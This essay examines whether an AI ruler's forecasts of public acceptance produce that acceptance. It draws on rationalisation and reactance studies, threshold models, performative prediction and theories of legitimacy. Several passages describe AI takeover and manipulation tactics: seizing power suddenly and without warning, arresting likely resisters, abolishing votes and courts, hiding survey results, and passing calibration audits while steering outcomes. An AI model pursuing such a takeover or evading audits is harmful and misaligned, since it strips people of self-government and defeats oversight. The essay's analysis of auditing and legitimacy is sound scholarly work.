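People rationalise a situation when they persuade themselves that it is better than they would otherwise think. The psychologist Kristin Laurin suspected that people do this more once a change has happened. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she tested the idea on three real changes.

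One case Laurin studied was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and surveyed some on the Tuesday before the ban and others on the Tuesday after. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* reports that those surveyed afterwards found the ban less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights. But the two groups were different people, and opponents may have been keener to take the survey before the ban began.

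In Ontario, Laurin surveyed 248 smokers about a coming ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Those who answered again just before the ban gave much the same estimates, but those who answered again after it took effect said they had done less of their smoking there than they had first reported. Laurin suggests that they adjusted their memories so that the law would upset them less. Some may have been reluctant to admit to a habit that was now illegal.

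The strongest evidence comes from Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Laurin asked the same 621 Americans for their views of Trump's presidency in December, about a week before the inauguration, and in the days just after it. She registered the design and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards. Attitudes improved after the inauguration, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought Trump performed badly on the day. The improvement didn't depend on whether people had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, a growing sense that the presidency was real seemed to explain it.

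Laurin measured attitudes only days after each change, so these studies can't show how long the effect lasts. The Association for Psychological Science adds that support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court decision that established those rights across the United States. It also says that attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage. Many other things can change opinion in a year, though.

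Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed measure will overestimate the opposition it meets. If so, an AI could sincerely forecast more acceptance than any survey had found. In the opening example, the AI would forecast 53% acceptance when only 47% accepted the idea, and it would be right if it took power.

People may also start to accept an outcome before it happens. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire began with an invented forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1%. Depending on the version, the experts predicted a tie, or a lead of four or eight points for either George W. Bush or Al Gore.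 People then rated how desirable they would find each man's presidency.

Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when the forecast favoured them. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose, and there was weaker evidence that they liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win. People who supported neither party didn't change their ratings. In the American experiment on three policies, by contrast, people near the middle changed their views most. Perhaps people rationalise an outcome only if they care about it. The two experiments also asked different questions, and someone can find a president more tolerable without becoming more likely to vote for him.

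Because the invented forecast was about votes, people may have been following the majority, as they might after seeing a poll. Kay and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 203 Stanford students considered a change in tuition fees that the university's trustees would decide. They told the students that the chance of the change was 20%, 50% or 80%. Students found a very large increase less undesirable the more likely it was, and a very large decrease less attractive the less likely it was. Likelihood made no difference to how they felt about very small changes.

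A separate group of 183 students read the same statements and rated how likely the change was on a nine-point scale. The average was 4.3 for those who read 20% and 6.0 for those who read 80%, so they seem to have only partly believed the figures. A forecast may affect what people want without fully convincing them.

An earlier study, by McGuire and McGuire in 1991, looked for rationalisation of events such as a rise in ticket prices for major sports, but found none. Kay and colleagues think this was because the events mattered too little to the students who took part. This explanation fits their own results, but they came up with it after the fact. In any case, few people would be indifferent to an AI taking over the government.

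*COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* describes a related experiment that presented a Covid travel pass to some Americans as part of the status quo. They considered the pass more important than a control group did and, on most measures, less unfair. The framing may just have reassured them that such passes were normal, so the difference isn't necessarily due to rationalisation.

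### Resenting it instead

The well-established psychological theory of reactance predicts the opposite. It holds that people feel an urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. In a 1966 experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. On this theory, people would value governing themselves more once an AI tried to stop them.

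Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. They told 76 students that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some students also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, those told that the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those told that it still depended on a vote were less favourable. Both effects came from students who drove often.

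In a further study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who thought the ban was certain came to value phone use less than people who read about no ban. Those who thought officials might still vote it down valued phone use more, whether the chance of that was small or reasonable. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people think better of a law when nobody seems to oppose it, because that should have applied to an Indian law too.

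Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, is that people gain nothing by fighting a restriction they can't change. If they have a chance of beating it, wanting the freedom more motivates them to fight.

An announcement that an AI will *probably* take power might therefore cause more resentment than the takeover itself. In the opening example, acceptance might fall below 47% while people still hoped to prevent the takeover, then rise to 53% once they could no longer prevent it. An AI that relied on surveys from the first period would underestimate its eventual support. One that anticipated both periods would have a reason to take over quickly and without warning. But Laurin and colleagues caution that some restrictions may be too sudden or too abhorrent for people to rationalise. Their example is the American government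 announcing that the state would arrange all marriages, and people might see rule by an AI as closer to that than to a new speed limit.

These findings don't fully agree. Kay and colleagues found that students minded a large fee increase less when it was 80% likely than when it was 20% likely, but in the phone study, people resented a likely ban about as much as a less likely one. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the fee study had no group that heard nothing about fees. The students could have resented the increase at every likelihood, only less so at 80%. The results may also differ because a fee increase costs people money but doesn't forbid them anything.

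The speed-limit study had only about 25 students in each group, and the result for the uncertain law fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Kay or Laurin worked on every study that has found rationalisation here, except the one on Covid passes, so the results are less independent than they might look. People can also resist a restriction that is certain. *How do I carry all this now* examines consumers' resistance to Chile's nationwide ban on plastic bags in 2019.

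Some people might resent the forecast as well as the takeover. Across five studies of consumers, Wu, Cutright and Fitzsimons (2011) found that people who particularly value being unconstrained often reject what they learn about their own personalities, even when it is neutral or flattering, because it feels like a limit on who they can be. A private letter from the AI predicting that the recipient will accept its rule could alienate such people.

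### Complying because others comply

Rationalisation and reactance change what people think of a ruler. A takeover can also change what people do without changing what they think, because resisting is more dangerous alone than in a crowd. Suppose that in another city, 5% of people resist the AI whatever happens, 55% resist only if they expect at least 20% of the city to resist, and 40% never resist.

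| Share of the city | If people expect 5% to resist | If people expect 60% to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Resist | Resist |
| 55% | Comply | Resist |
| 40% | Comply | Comply |
| Total resistance | 5% | 60% |

Forecasts of 5% and 60% resistance are both correct if people believe them. After a forecast of 5%, 95% of the city complies, but about 58% of those who comply (55 of every 95) would rather resist and are waiting for others to start. In the crowd-following city described earlier, the forecast changed how many people accepted the AI, but here it changes only how many comply. At most 40% accept the AI in either case, and possibly fewer, since some of the people who never resist may just be afraid.

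The AI can make people expect little resistance by acting as if it expects none. If it uses no guards when it takes over government buildings, people may infer that it has good evidence hardly anyone will resist, because otherwise it would be taking a serious risk. This might persuade people who would ignore an announcement, although a bluff would look the same. Acting on a forecast of resistance could make that forecast wrong. An AI that privately expected 60% to resist might arrest the most determined 5% the night before. If the other 55% saw empty streets in the morning, they would stay at home.

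The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. An AI would make a similar mistake if it saw 5% of the city resisting and concluded that the other 95% were content.

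In the model, F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If r(t) is the share resisting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Resistance settles at a fixed point, where F(r) = r, and correct forecasts are fixed points too. In the city, F(0%) and F(5%) are both 5%, so if people go only by what they see, resistance starts at 5% and stays there without anyone making a forecast. But F(20%) is 60%, so anything that raised resistance to 20% would make it jump to 60%. Reactance could do this if the takeover made 15% of the city, all from the middle group, angry enough to resist alone. Resistance would then reach 20%, and the rest of the middle group would join. If only 14% were that angry, resistance would stop at 19%.

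Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's original work included no empirical tests. They also question the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, the probability that a person takes part is

p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. If m is 0.2, one of the two values they mainly use, someone with a threshold of 20% has about a 5% chance of joining when 5% are resisting.

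That small chance is enough to change the result for the city. Applying the formula to the middle group raises resistance from 5% to 7.6%, then 9.3%, then 10.7%, and to about 60% after nine rounds. If m is 0.3, resistance stops just below 6%. A forecast of 5% could therefore be nearly right or badly wrong depending on how impulsive people are, and an AI would find their impulsiveness hard to measure in advance. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such chance behaviour may help explain why the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as surprises.

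In the city, two forecasts can be correct because everyone relies on the same published number. Economist Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) instead models citizens who each have their own imperfect information about how well the regime could withstand an uprising. The regime can add propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is. Citizens know it has a motive to do this, but the propaganda may still influence them because they can't fully separate it from the facts. This model has only one equilibrium, so the regime can't choose between two outcomes just by announcing one of them, though it can still try to keep people at home by looking strong.

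### Losing the means to refuse

A ruler that expects acceptance may see little point in paying for elections, courts or other ways for people to refuse. Suppose an AI's courts settle all disputes unless people ask for a human judge. In every district, 12% of people would ask if their district had a human judge, but nobody would travel to another district for one. The AI forecasts that 4% of the population will ask, so it keeps human judges in only a third of the districts, and 4% ask.

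The forecast seems perfect if the AI looks only at the national total, but comparing districts shows that 12% ask in districts with a judge and nobody asks in the others. Once the AI has dismissed the last judge, neither it nor anyone else can make that comparison.

Closing an institution such as a court raises compliance directly, because people can no longer use it. It might raise acceptance too. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Laurin had earlier found people rationalising situations they could not physically escape. The 2012 paper's definition doesn't count a restriction as absolute if opponents might get it repealed, so the chance to vote an AI out of office could sustain resentment. An AI whose goal was acceptance would then have a reason to abolish the vote.

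There is also evidence that abolishing the vote would reduce support for the AI. Kay and colleagues note that democratic institutions enjoy relatively high consent partly because they give people a voice, so the losers trust that they can influence later decisions. They cite research in which people supported the political system more after voting, even if their candidate had lost. None of these studies compares that benefit with the effect of leaving people no way out.

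People might also get used to new institutions without giving up their old principles. In *System justification and democracy*, Vargas Salfate, Scheffauer and Gil de Zúñiga found that people see current political institutions, but not the core values of liberal democracy, as part of the status quo. They describe earlier results on this question as inconsistent. If they are right, people could get used to an AI council in place of a parliament and still believe they should be able to elect it.

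Institutions also help people find out what others want. In the city where 55% would resist only if others did, a trusted secret ballot could ask people whether they would resist if a fifth of the city did. Sixty per cent would say yes, and after seeing the result, they would resist. Without a ballot, an opposition party or a free press, people see only the 5% who are already resisting. The AI might know the real figure from its own confidential surveys, and would have an obvious reason to keep it secret.

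Even a ruler that has closed every institution at home can't easily control events abroad. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, writing during the Arab uprisings of 2011, speculated that people rationalise what a regime does while it seems permanent, but may turn against it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. If a neighbouring city got rid of its AI, people in this one would see that theirs could fall too, and would expect more of their fellow citizens to resist it. Years of compliance could then end within days, even if the AI was governing no worse than before.

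## If the forecast proves accurate, was the acceptance already there?

An AI ruler whose forecasts of acceptance kept coming true could cite its record as proof that it was only measuring public opinion. An auditor might begin by checking its calibration, for example whether about 70% of the people it gave a 70% chance of accepting did accept. Passing this check would show very little, because the check only covers what people did after the AI had announced its forecasts or acted on them, and can't show what the same people would have done without them.

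### Passing every test while influencing people

Auditors can make calibration tests stricter by applying them to particular groups. Let y be 1 if a person accepts and 0 if they refuse, p the AI's forecast for that person, and x the person's characteristics. A test is a function c(x, p) that says how much weight each person gets, and the AI passes if

average of c(x, p) × (y − p) ≈ 0

For example, c might be 1 for women over 60 in the north with forecasts near 70%, and 0 for everyone else. The AI passes if about 70% of those women accept. Researchers call a forecaster multicalibrated if it passes a whole collection of such tests.

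Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass any finite list of these tests almost perfectly, however its forecasts influence outcomes, as long as no test treats nearly identical forecasts very differently. The proof assumes that forecasts change what people do but not their recorded characteristics. In outline, the method works like this:

1. For each new person, the AI considers every forecast it could give. For each one, it adds up its past errors, giving most weight to similar people who received similar forecasts.
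2. It gives the forecast at which those errors cancel out. If no forecast does this, it says 0% or 100%, depending on whether its past forecasts were too high or too low.
3. After enough people, it stops learning. For each later person, it picks one of the forecasting rules it used along the way at random.

The first two steps work even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome that makes the AI's forecasts look worst, so they also work when ordinary people react to a forecast. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so quadrupling the number of people halves it. The AI doesn't need to know its response curve, or even that it has one.

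A forecaster can be accurate because its forecasts influence people, though Perdomo remarks that someone looking at the results might think it was just very good and had no influence at all. One of the paper's examples shows how large the influence could be. Suppose the AI writes to every citizen, giving the chance that they will accept its rule. If the letter gives a chance of 50% or less, the actual chance is one point higher, and if it gives more than 50%, the actual chance is one point lower. A letter giving 0% therefore leads to a 1% chance of acceptance, and a letter giving 100% leads to 99%.

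No single forecast is correct here. But the AI can send letters forecasting 50% acceptance to a random half of the citizens and letters forecasting 50.1% to the rest. Acceptance is 51% in the first half and 49.1% in the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. The two forecasts are wrong by about one point in opposite directions, and only a test that separated 50% from 50.1% would detect the errors.

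The average squared error is about 0.25, almost the largest possible in this example. If the letter had given everyone a forecast of 100%, or everyone a forecast of 0%, the error would have been only 0.01. The AI could therefore have made almost everyone accept or almost everyone refuse, but an auditor who saw the calibrated forecasts would probably conclude that the country was evenly split and that the AI couldn't tell its supporters from its opponents.

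Few populations would be so suggestible, but the problem also arises in less suggestible ones. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster passing a suitable set of tests is performatively stable, at least for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error. In the 55% district, the stable forecast of 58.3% would pass the tests every year, even though 3.3 points of the acceptance come from the forecast.

### Accurate models that harm patients

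Hospitals that use predictive models to decide whom to treat already face a version of this problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients and still look accurate.

Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

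An invented example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose the two groups are the same size and that, when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the extra deaths in the fast-growing group have widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

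A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. Retraining would also remove this mismatch. The new model would correctly predict 20%, and the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulated data, so their results don't show how often this happens in real hospitals. In the simulations, it happened without extreme treatment effects. Doctors do use some predictions in this way, such as the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile. American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI also seems to focus on predictive performance. That could also lead hospitals to make the opposite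 mistake and withdraw a model that was working, because a model's predictions become less accurate when it directs treatment to high-risk patients and the treatment saves them.

One result in the paper is more useful to an auditor. If a model is calibrated on data from before its use and again on data from afterwards, then using it either left treatments the same or changed them only for patients to whom treatment made no difference. An auditor of an AI ruler would therefore compare the forecast with opinion twice, once before anyone has heard it or acted on it and once after, because accuracy since the announcement is not enough to show that the forecast had no effect. If it was correct both times, it probably had none, provided that nothing else changed opinion in between and each group had its own forecast. With one forecast for everyone, gains in one group could hide losses in another.

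Acting on a forecast can also stop the forecaster from noticing when the world changes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. This excludes stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, and their survival gets worse. If the technology then improves enough to help them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it. An AI that judged a province hostile and stopped consulting it could likewise miss a change of opinion there.

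### Acceptance found and acceptance produced

To separate what a forecast found from what it produced, an auditor needs the baseline:

acceptance produced = acceptance under the forecast − baseline

In the crowd-following city, suppose a quarter of the undecided 40% would accept if the AI made no forecast. Together with the 30% who always accept, they make a baseline of 40%. A forecast of 70% comes true, but the forecast itself produced 30 of those 70 points. The table compares this with the city's other correct forecast, and with a second city where 70% accept whatever the AI says.

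| | Baseline | Forecast | Acceptance | Produced by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-following city | 40% | 70% | 70% | 30 points |
| Crowd-following city | 40% | 30% | 30% | −10 points |
| City of settled opinion | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

All three forecasts are exactly right, but one produced almost half of the acceptance it predicted, another removed a quarter of the existing acceptance, and the third had no effect on acceptance.

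The 30-point increase is a net effect. If an auditor knew only that acceptance rose from 40% to 70%, the share of people who accepted only because of the forecast could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It would be 60% if everyone who would otherwise have refused accepted because of the forecast, while 30% of the population switched from accepting to refusing. In the crowd-following city, a forecast of 70% doesn't cause anyone to refuse, so the share is 30%.

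Working out which individuals the forecast persuaded is harder still. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, imagines two coma patients, Avery and Blake. Tests predict a poor outcome for both, doctors withdraw life support, and both die. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have recovered. Mertens calls the prediction operative in Avery's case, since it changed only how the outcome came about, and transformative in Blake's, since it changed the outcome itself. Because the prediction comes true in both cases, the hospital's records would look the same, and the doctors would get no sign that they had made a mistake.

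In the city, 10% of adults are in Avery's position. They were undecided and would have accepted without a forecast, but after hearing one, they might sincerely say that the majority persuaded them. The 30% who accepted only because of the forecast are in Blake's position. A survey that asked people why they accepted might therefore put the forecast's effect at 40 percentage points instead of 30. Mertens thinks it may be impossible to tell the two groups apart afterwards. That seems right for any one person, but auditors can sometimes estimate the size of each group.

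### Estimating what a forecast did

The most reliable way to find out is to withhold the forecast from some people at random. If 70% of those who hear it accept and 40% of the others do, the forecast raised acceptance by about 30 percentage points, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would usually shift the estimate by no more than about 4 points.

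Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar trial for medical models, in which randomly chosen doctors or clinics get access to the model and others don't. They warn against simply comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests some easier remedies. An AI that learns from past cases could give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions had influenced. Researchers could also look at patients whose doctors had no AI prediction, or who got treatment despite a bad one. But doctors may have ignored a bad prediction because the patient looked stronger than the model predicted. Likewise, people who never hear an AI ruler's forecast may differ from those who do, for instance because they avoid the ruler's broadcasts.

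Past records can sometimes take the place of a trial, under conditions set out by Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They want to learn

M(x, p) = E[y | x, do(p)]

which is the average outcome for people with characteristics x if the forecaster sets their forecast to p. The "do" marks the difference between setting a forecast and merely observing one. In effect, M is a separate response curve for each kind of person.

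It is usually hard to tell whether the acceptance was already there, because a model gives everyone with the same characteristics the same forecast. Suppose an AI forecasts a 70% chance of acceptance for everyone in the north and 30% for everyone in the south, and both forecasts prove accurate. Northerners may already have liked the AI more, or the two regions may have been identical until the forecasts created the difference. The records fit both explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

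Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the records can separate the two explanations.

- The forecasts contain some randomness, perhaps because the forecaster added noise to protect people's privacy. Similar people then get different forecasts, and an auditor can compare them. If the noise is small, this shows only what slightly different forecasts would do.
- The forecasting model is more complicated than the behaviour it predicts. Suppose that, apart from the forecast, acceptance rises with age in a straight line, but the AI's forecasts follow a curve. Any curve in acceptance must then come from the forecasts, and if it is 0.4 times as strong as theirs, the pull is 0.4.
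- The forecast takes only a few values. Suppose the AI writes "we expect your support" to everyone whose score is above 50 and "we expect your opposition" to everyone else. People who score 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly identical, so if 48% accept just below the line and 60% just above it, the letter made about 12 points of difference.

The methods based on complexity and on a few fixed values need strong assumptions. If acceptance curves with age for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, an auditor will wrongly attribute the curve to them. To draw conclusions about people far from the dividing line, the auditor must also assume that a forecast affects everyone equally. That is false in the city, where a forecast moves only the undecided. All three methods need a record of both the forecasts and the outcomes, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call for such record-keeping to become standard practice.

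They tested the methods on American census data with invented effects. When none of the three conditions held, giving a statistical model the past forecasts made its predictions worse for people who later received different forecasts. Meeting any one of the conditions fixed this.

Without such methods, comparing forecasts with outcomes can even suggest an effect in the wrong direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss systems that warn teachers which pupils are likely to drop out of school. If a warning brings extra help that cuts a pupil's risk from 40% to 30%, and pupils without warnings have a risk of 5%, the warned pupils still drop out far more often. Someone looking only at these rates might think the warnings made pupils drop out.

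### Applying the methods to a ruler

These methods work best when the forecaster affects people one at a time. A ruler affects everyone at once, and auditors can't hide from people who governs them. If the AI withheld its forecast from half the city's neighbourhoods, people there would still be living under its rule. The same would be true in the trials of a counterfactual oracle where its answer is erased before anyone reads it. The takeover might therefore have produced some of the acceptance that auditors would measure as the baseline.

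News would also spread between neighbourhoods. Suppose half of the undecided people in the uninformed neighbourhoods hear about the forecast of 70% from friends. They all accept, as do a quarter of the undecided people who don't hear about it, so acceptance there is 30% + 20% + 5%, or 55%. The trial then finds an effect of 15 points when the true effect is 30. If everyone hears about the forecast, the two groups are identical and the trial finds no effect, even though the forecast raised acceptance in both. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that each person responds only to their own forecast, and leave such spillovers to future work.

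Measuring the effect of the AI's rule itself would require a population it doesn't govern. Foreign countries differ in too many ways to be a good comparison. If the AI took over provinces one at a time in random order, the provinces still waiting could serve as a comparison until it governed them all. But people there would know their turn was coming, and could start to resent the takeover or get used to it before it happened.

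Auditors could still learn something from a trial of the announcement. If hearing the forecast can only make people more likely to accept, leaks between neighbourhoods shrink the measured difference, so a difference of 15 points in the city would mean that the forecast raised acceptance by at least 15. Choosing islands or distant towns instead of neighbouring streets would reduce the leaks. The AI would also have to govern both groups in the same way, and someone other than the AI would have to draw the lots and run the survey.

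A government might object to withholding information and offer to vary the figure slightly instead, telling some towns 67% and others 73%. This could work well in a district where each extra point in the forecast has the same effect, but not in the crowd-following city, where both figures are above the 50% at which the undecided switch. Acceptance would be 70% in every town, and the auditor would conclude that the forecast had no influence when it had raised acceptance by 30 points. To find the effect, the trial would have to include some towns that heard no forecast or heard one below 50%.

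Changes to the AI's forecasting model are another source of evidence. An auditor could build a separate model that predicts each district's acceptance from its characteristics alone. This model would predict accurately as long as the AI's forecasts stayed the same. If the AI then raised its forecasts by 10 points and the pull was 0.4, acceptance would be 4 points higher than the auditor's model predicted. Other events could cause the same gap, so the auditor should check whether it also appeared in districts where the forecast hadn't changed.

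The best evidence about the original baseline would come from before the AI took power. An independent body could run a confidential survey before anyone published a forecast, and the AI could seal its own forecast at the same time. Comparing both with later acceptance would give a rough estimate of the combined effect of the forecast, the takeover and everything else that happened since. The survey would become less useful the longer the AI ruled, because opinion would have changed over ten years under any government.

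## Does acceptance that a forecast produced count as consent?

In the crowd-following city, a forecast of 70% raised acceptance of the AI from 40% to 70%. An auditor may be able to measure that increase, but no survey can show whether the extra 30 points help justify the AI's rule. Political theorists disagree about whether they do, because they have different views of what makes any government legitimate.

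### Legitimacy as belief

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. An AI that controlled the army would have power whatever people thought of it, but not necessarily authority. According to Rossi's *Critical Responsiveness* (2024), Weber held that authority rests on people's belief that their rulers have a rightful claim to obedience. Many social scientists still use "legitimacy" to mean that belief.

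On this view, the extra 30 points count as much as the other 40, provided people sincerely believe the AI has a right to rule, however they came to believe it. Weber expected rulers to encourage the belief, and wrote that every highly privileged group develops a myth of its own natural superiority.

Obedience out of fear or for gain doesn't count as legitimacy in Weber's sense, though. People who register with the AI to keep their wages don't make it legitimate, and neither do people who would resist if they thought others would join them. An AI could produce 96% compliance and still have very little legitimacy.

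Weber was mainly describing how rule works, but some philosophers draw from his description a standard for judging it. Amanda Greene, whom Rossi discusses, argues that widespread belief in a government's legitimacy is valuable because it allows stability with little brutality or intimidation. An AI ruler accepted by 70% of its subjects would probably need fewer guards than one accepted by 30%, and that benefit is real even if an announcement produced the acceptance. Rossi replies that agreement between a ruler and its subjects is not enough, because the ruler may have created it by teaching them its own values.

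### Williams's test

The British philosopher Bernard Williams wanted to exclude that kind of agreement. He thought a state must offer everyone it governs a justification that makes sense to them. A state that relies on force alone merely dominates people, as Sparta did the Helots it had enslaved. His critical theory principle, which Aytac (2022) sets out in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, adds that people's acceptance of the justification doesn't count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced that acceptance.

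To apply the principle, Williams imagined people questioning their own beliefs. If they found that they accepted a claim only because somebody's power had made them accept it, they would have no reason to keep accepting it. Aytac sees the fault as circular reasoning. People believe that the system is just on their instructors' word, and they trust their instructors because the system gives those instructors authority, so neither belief has independent support.

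For the AI's forecast, the test has four steps:

1. Decide whether the forecast was an exercise of the AI's power. If the AI already governs and has banned all broadcasts but its own, it clearly was. If the AI is only a candidate for power, it may not have coerced anyone yet.
2. Work out whose acceptance depends on the forecast. In the city, it is the 30% who would otherwise have refused.
3. Tell those people what happened. Only 40% would have accepted if the AI had kept quiet, and it could have announced 30% and been just as accurate.
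4. Ask whether they still have a reason to accept the AI.

Their answers would depend on what the 70% had meant to them. Some may have taken it as evidence that the AI would rule well, reasoning that so many people wouldn't approve of a bad ruler. They lost that reason when they learned that most of the city hadn't approved independently. Others may have wanted whichever government most people would accept, to avoid a conflict. That reason still holds, because the majority is real even though the AI created it.

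The rest of the undecided keep accepting only while a majority does, so the outcome depends on the size of the first group. If that group is 15% of the city and all of them withdraw, acceptance falls from 70% to 55%, which is still a majority. If it is 21%, acceptance falls to 49%, and the rest of the undecided then withdraw too, leaving 30%. People may react to being told how their acceptance arose, as they reacted to the forecast.

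The principle also depends on who produced the acceptance. If an independent newspaper had announced the 70% figure with the same result, the AI's power would have produced none of the acceptance, so all 70% would count. But people who took the figure as evidence would be just as mistaken, so anyone who objects mainly to that mistake needs a different principle.

### Does every state fail the test?

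Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that schooling always invalidates people's acceptance of a government. If it did, Williams's principle might condemn every government, because states run schools and decide what they teach. Newey points out that schools instil habits of obedience in every lesson, not just those on citizenship. But schools may also force pupils to learn Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and nobody thinks this invalidates their belief in it.

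The comparison helps governments less than it seems to. Pupils can check Boyle's law with a sealed syringe and a pressure gauge, whatever they think of the teacher. They can't check a government's right to rule by experiment, but they may have other evidence about it. A citizen who learned at school that elections were fair may also have watched a count or seen a government lose one. This citizen's acceptance can still count, because Williams's test disqualifies acceptance only when power is the sole reason for it. An AI that had removed every independent way of checking its claims would fail the test.

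Newey also objects that the test has no clear answer. Whether someone whom the state indoctrinated as a child would otherwise have accepted the state depends on what we imagine in place of the indoctrination. A randomised trial can help to settle the question for a single announcement, but hardly for the AI's rule as a whole. Without the AI, the city might have kept its old government or fallen into civil war. People might prefer the AI to a war but not to a working parliament, and the principle doesn't specify which comparison to use. Williams's wording avoids part of the problem because it concerns what people would have reason to accept if they understood their situation, rather than what they would have thought in another history.

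In Rossi's version of the principle, the fault is instead that the powerful judge their own case. A scholar may be the best critic of their own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on that scholar's review. An AI that forecasts its own acceptance, influences the result, runs the survey and then cites the figures is likewise reviewing its own work. Critics can show that the belief is an unreliable reason to support the AI without showing that the AI lied. They also don't need to show that it governs badly, because a belief with a suspect origin may still be true.

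This version applies more strongly the more unequal power is, and Rossi accepts that it amounts to an argument against hierarchy in general, from states to families. Anyone who thinks some hierarchies are harmless will find that hard to accept. But a principle that comes in degrees is useful for judging an AI ruler, because an AI that left the forecasts and surveys to independent bodies would be less suspect than one that kept control of both, even if neither was beyond suspicion.

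### Can power justify itself?

Much of the dispute about the critical theory principle is about whether Williams could consistently hold it. He was a political realist, who wanted to derive standards for politics from the nature of politics and not from prior moral principles. Hall's *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (2015) defends Williams's wider theory against the charge that it relies on hidden moral claims. Aytac thinks the principle doesn't fit that theory, because the principle condemns some acceptance that doesn't come from domination.

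Suppose the AI bars northerners from public jobs, and southerners come to see it as one of their own. The principle disqualifies the southerners' acceptance because the AI's power produced it, even though the AI has coerced only northerners. Aytac compares this to a police officer who arrests an attacker. The arrest makes a neighbour feel safer, and perhaps careless about going out at night, but the officer hasn't coerced the neighbour. Aytac would therefore disqualify acceptance only if the ruler also exercises the power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept.

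The revision is uncomfortable because the southerners' support would count in the AI's favour even though it rests on the mistreatment of northerners. Aytac suggests such a government could be partly legitimate, meaning legitimate for the people who accept it.

It isn't obvious how the revised principle applies to a forecast, since an announcement doesn't force anyone to do anything. Aytac applies the principle to a ruler who censors the press and then uses the resulting advantage in information to manipulate people, so an AI that closed the opposition newspaper to make its forecast of 70% come true would fail. But an AI might leave the press alone and still have an advantage in information because it understands people's reactions much better than they do. It could use that advantage deliberately, but the advantage wouldn't come from coercion, and the coercive source of the censor's advantage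 is part of Aytac's case against him. Rossi applies the principle to non-coercive power as well, which suits an AI better because much of its influence might come from skill.

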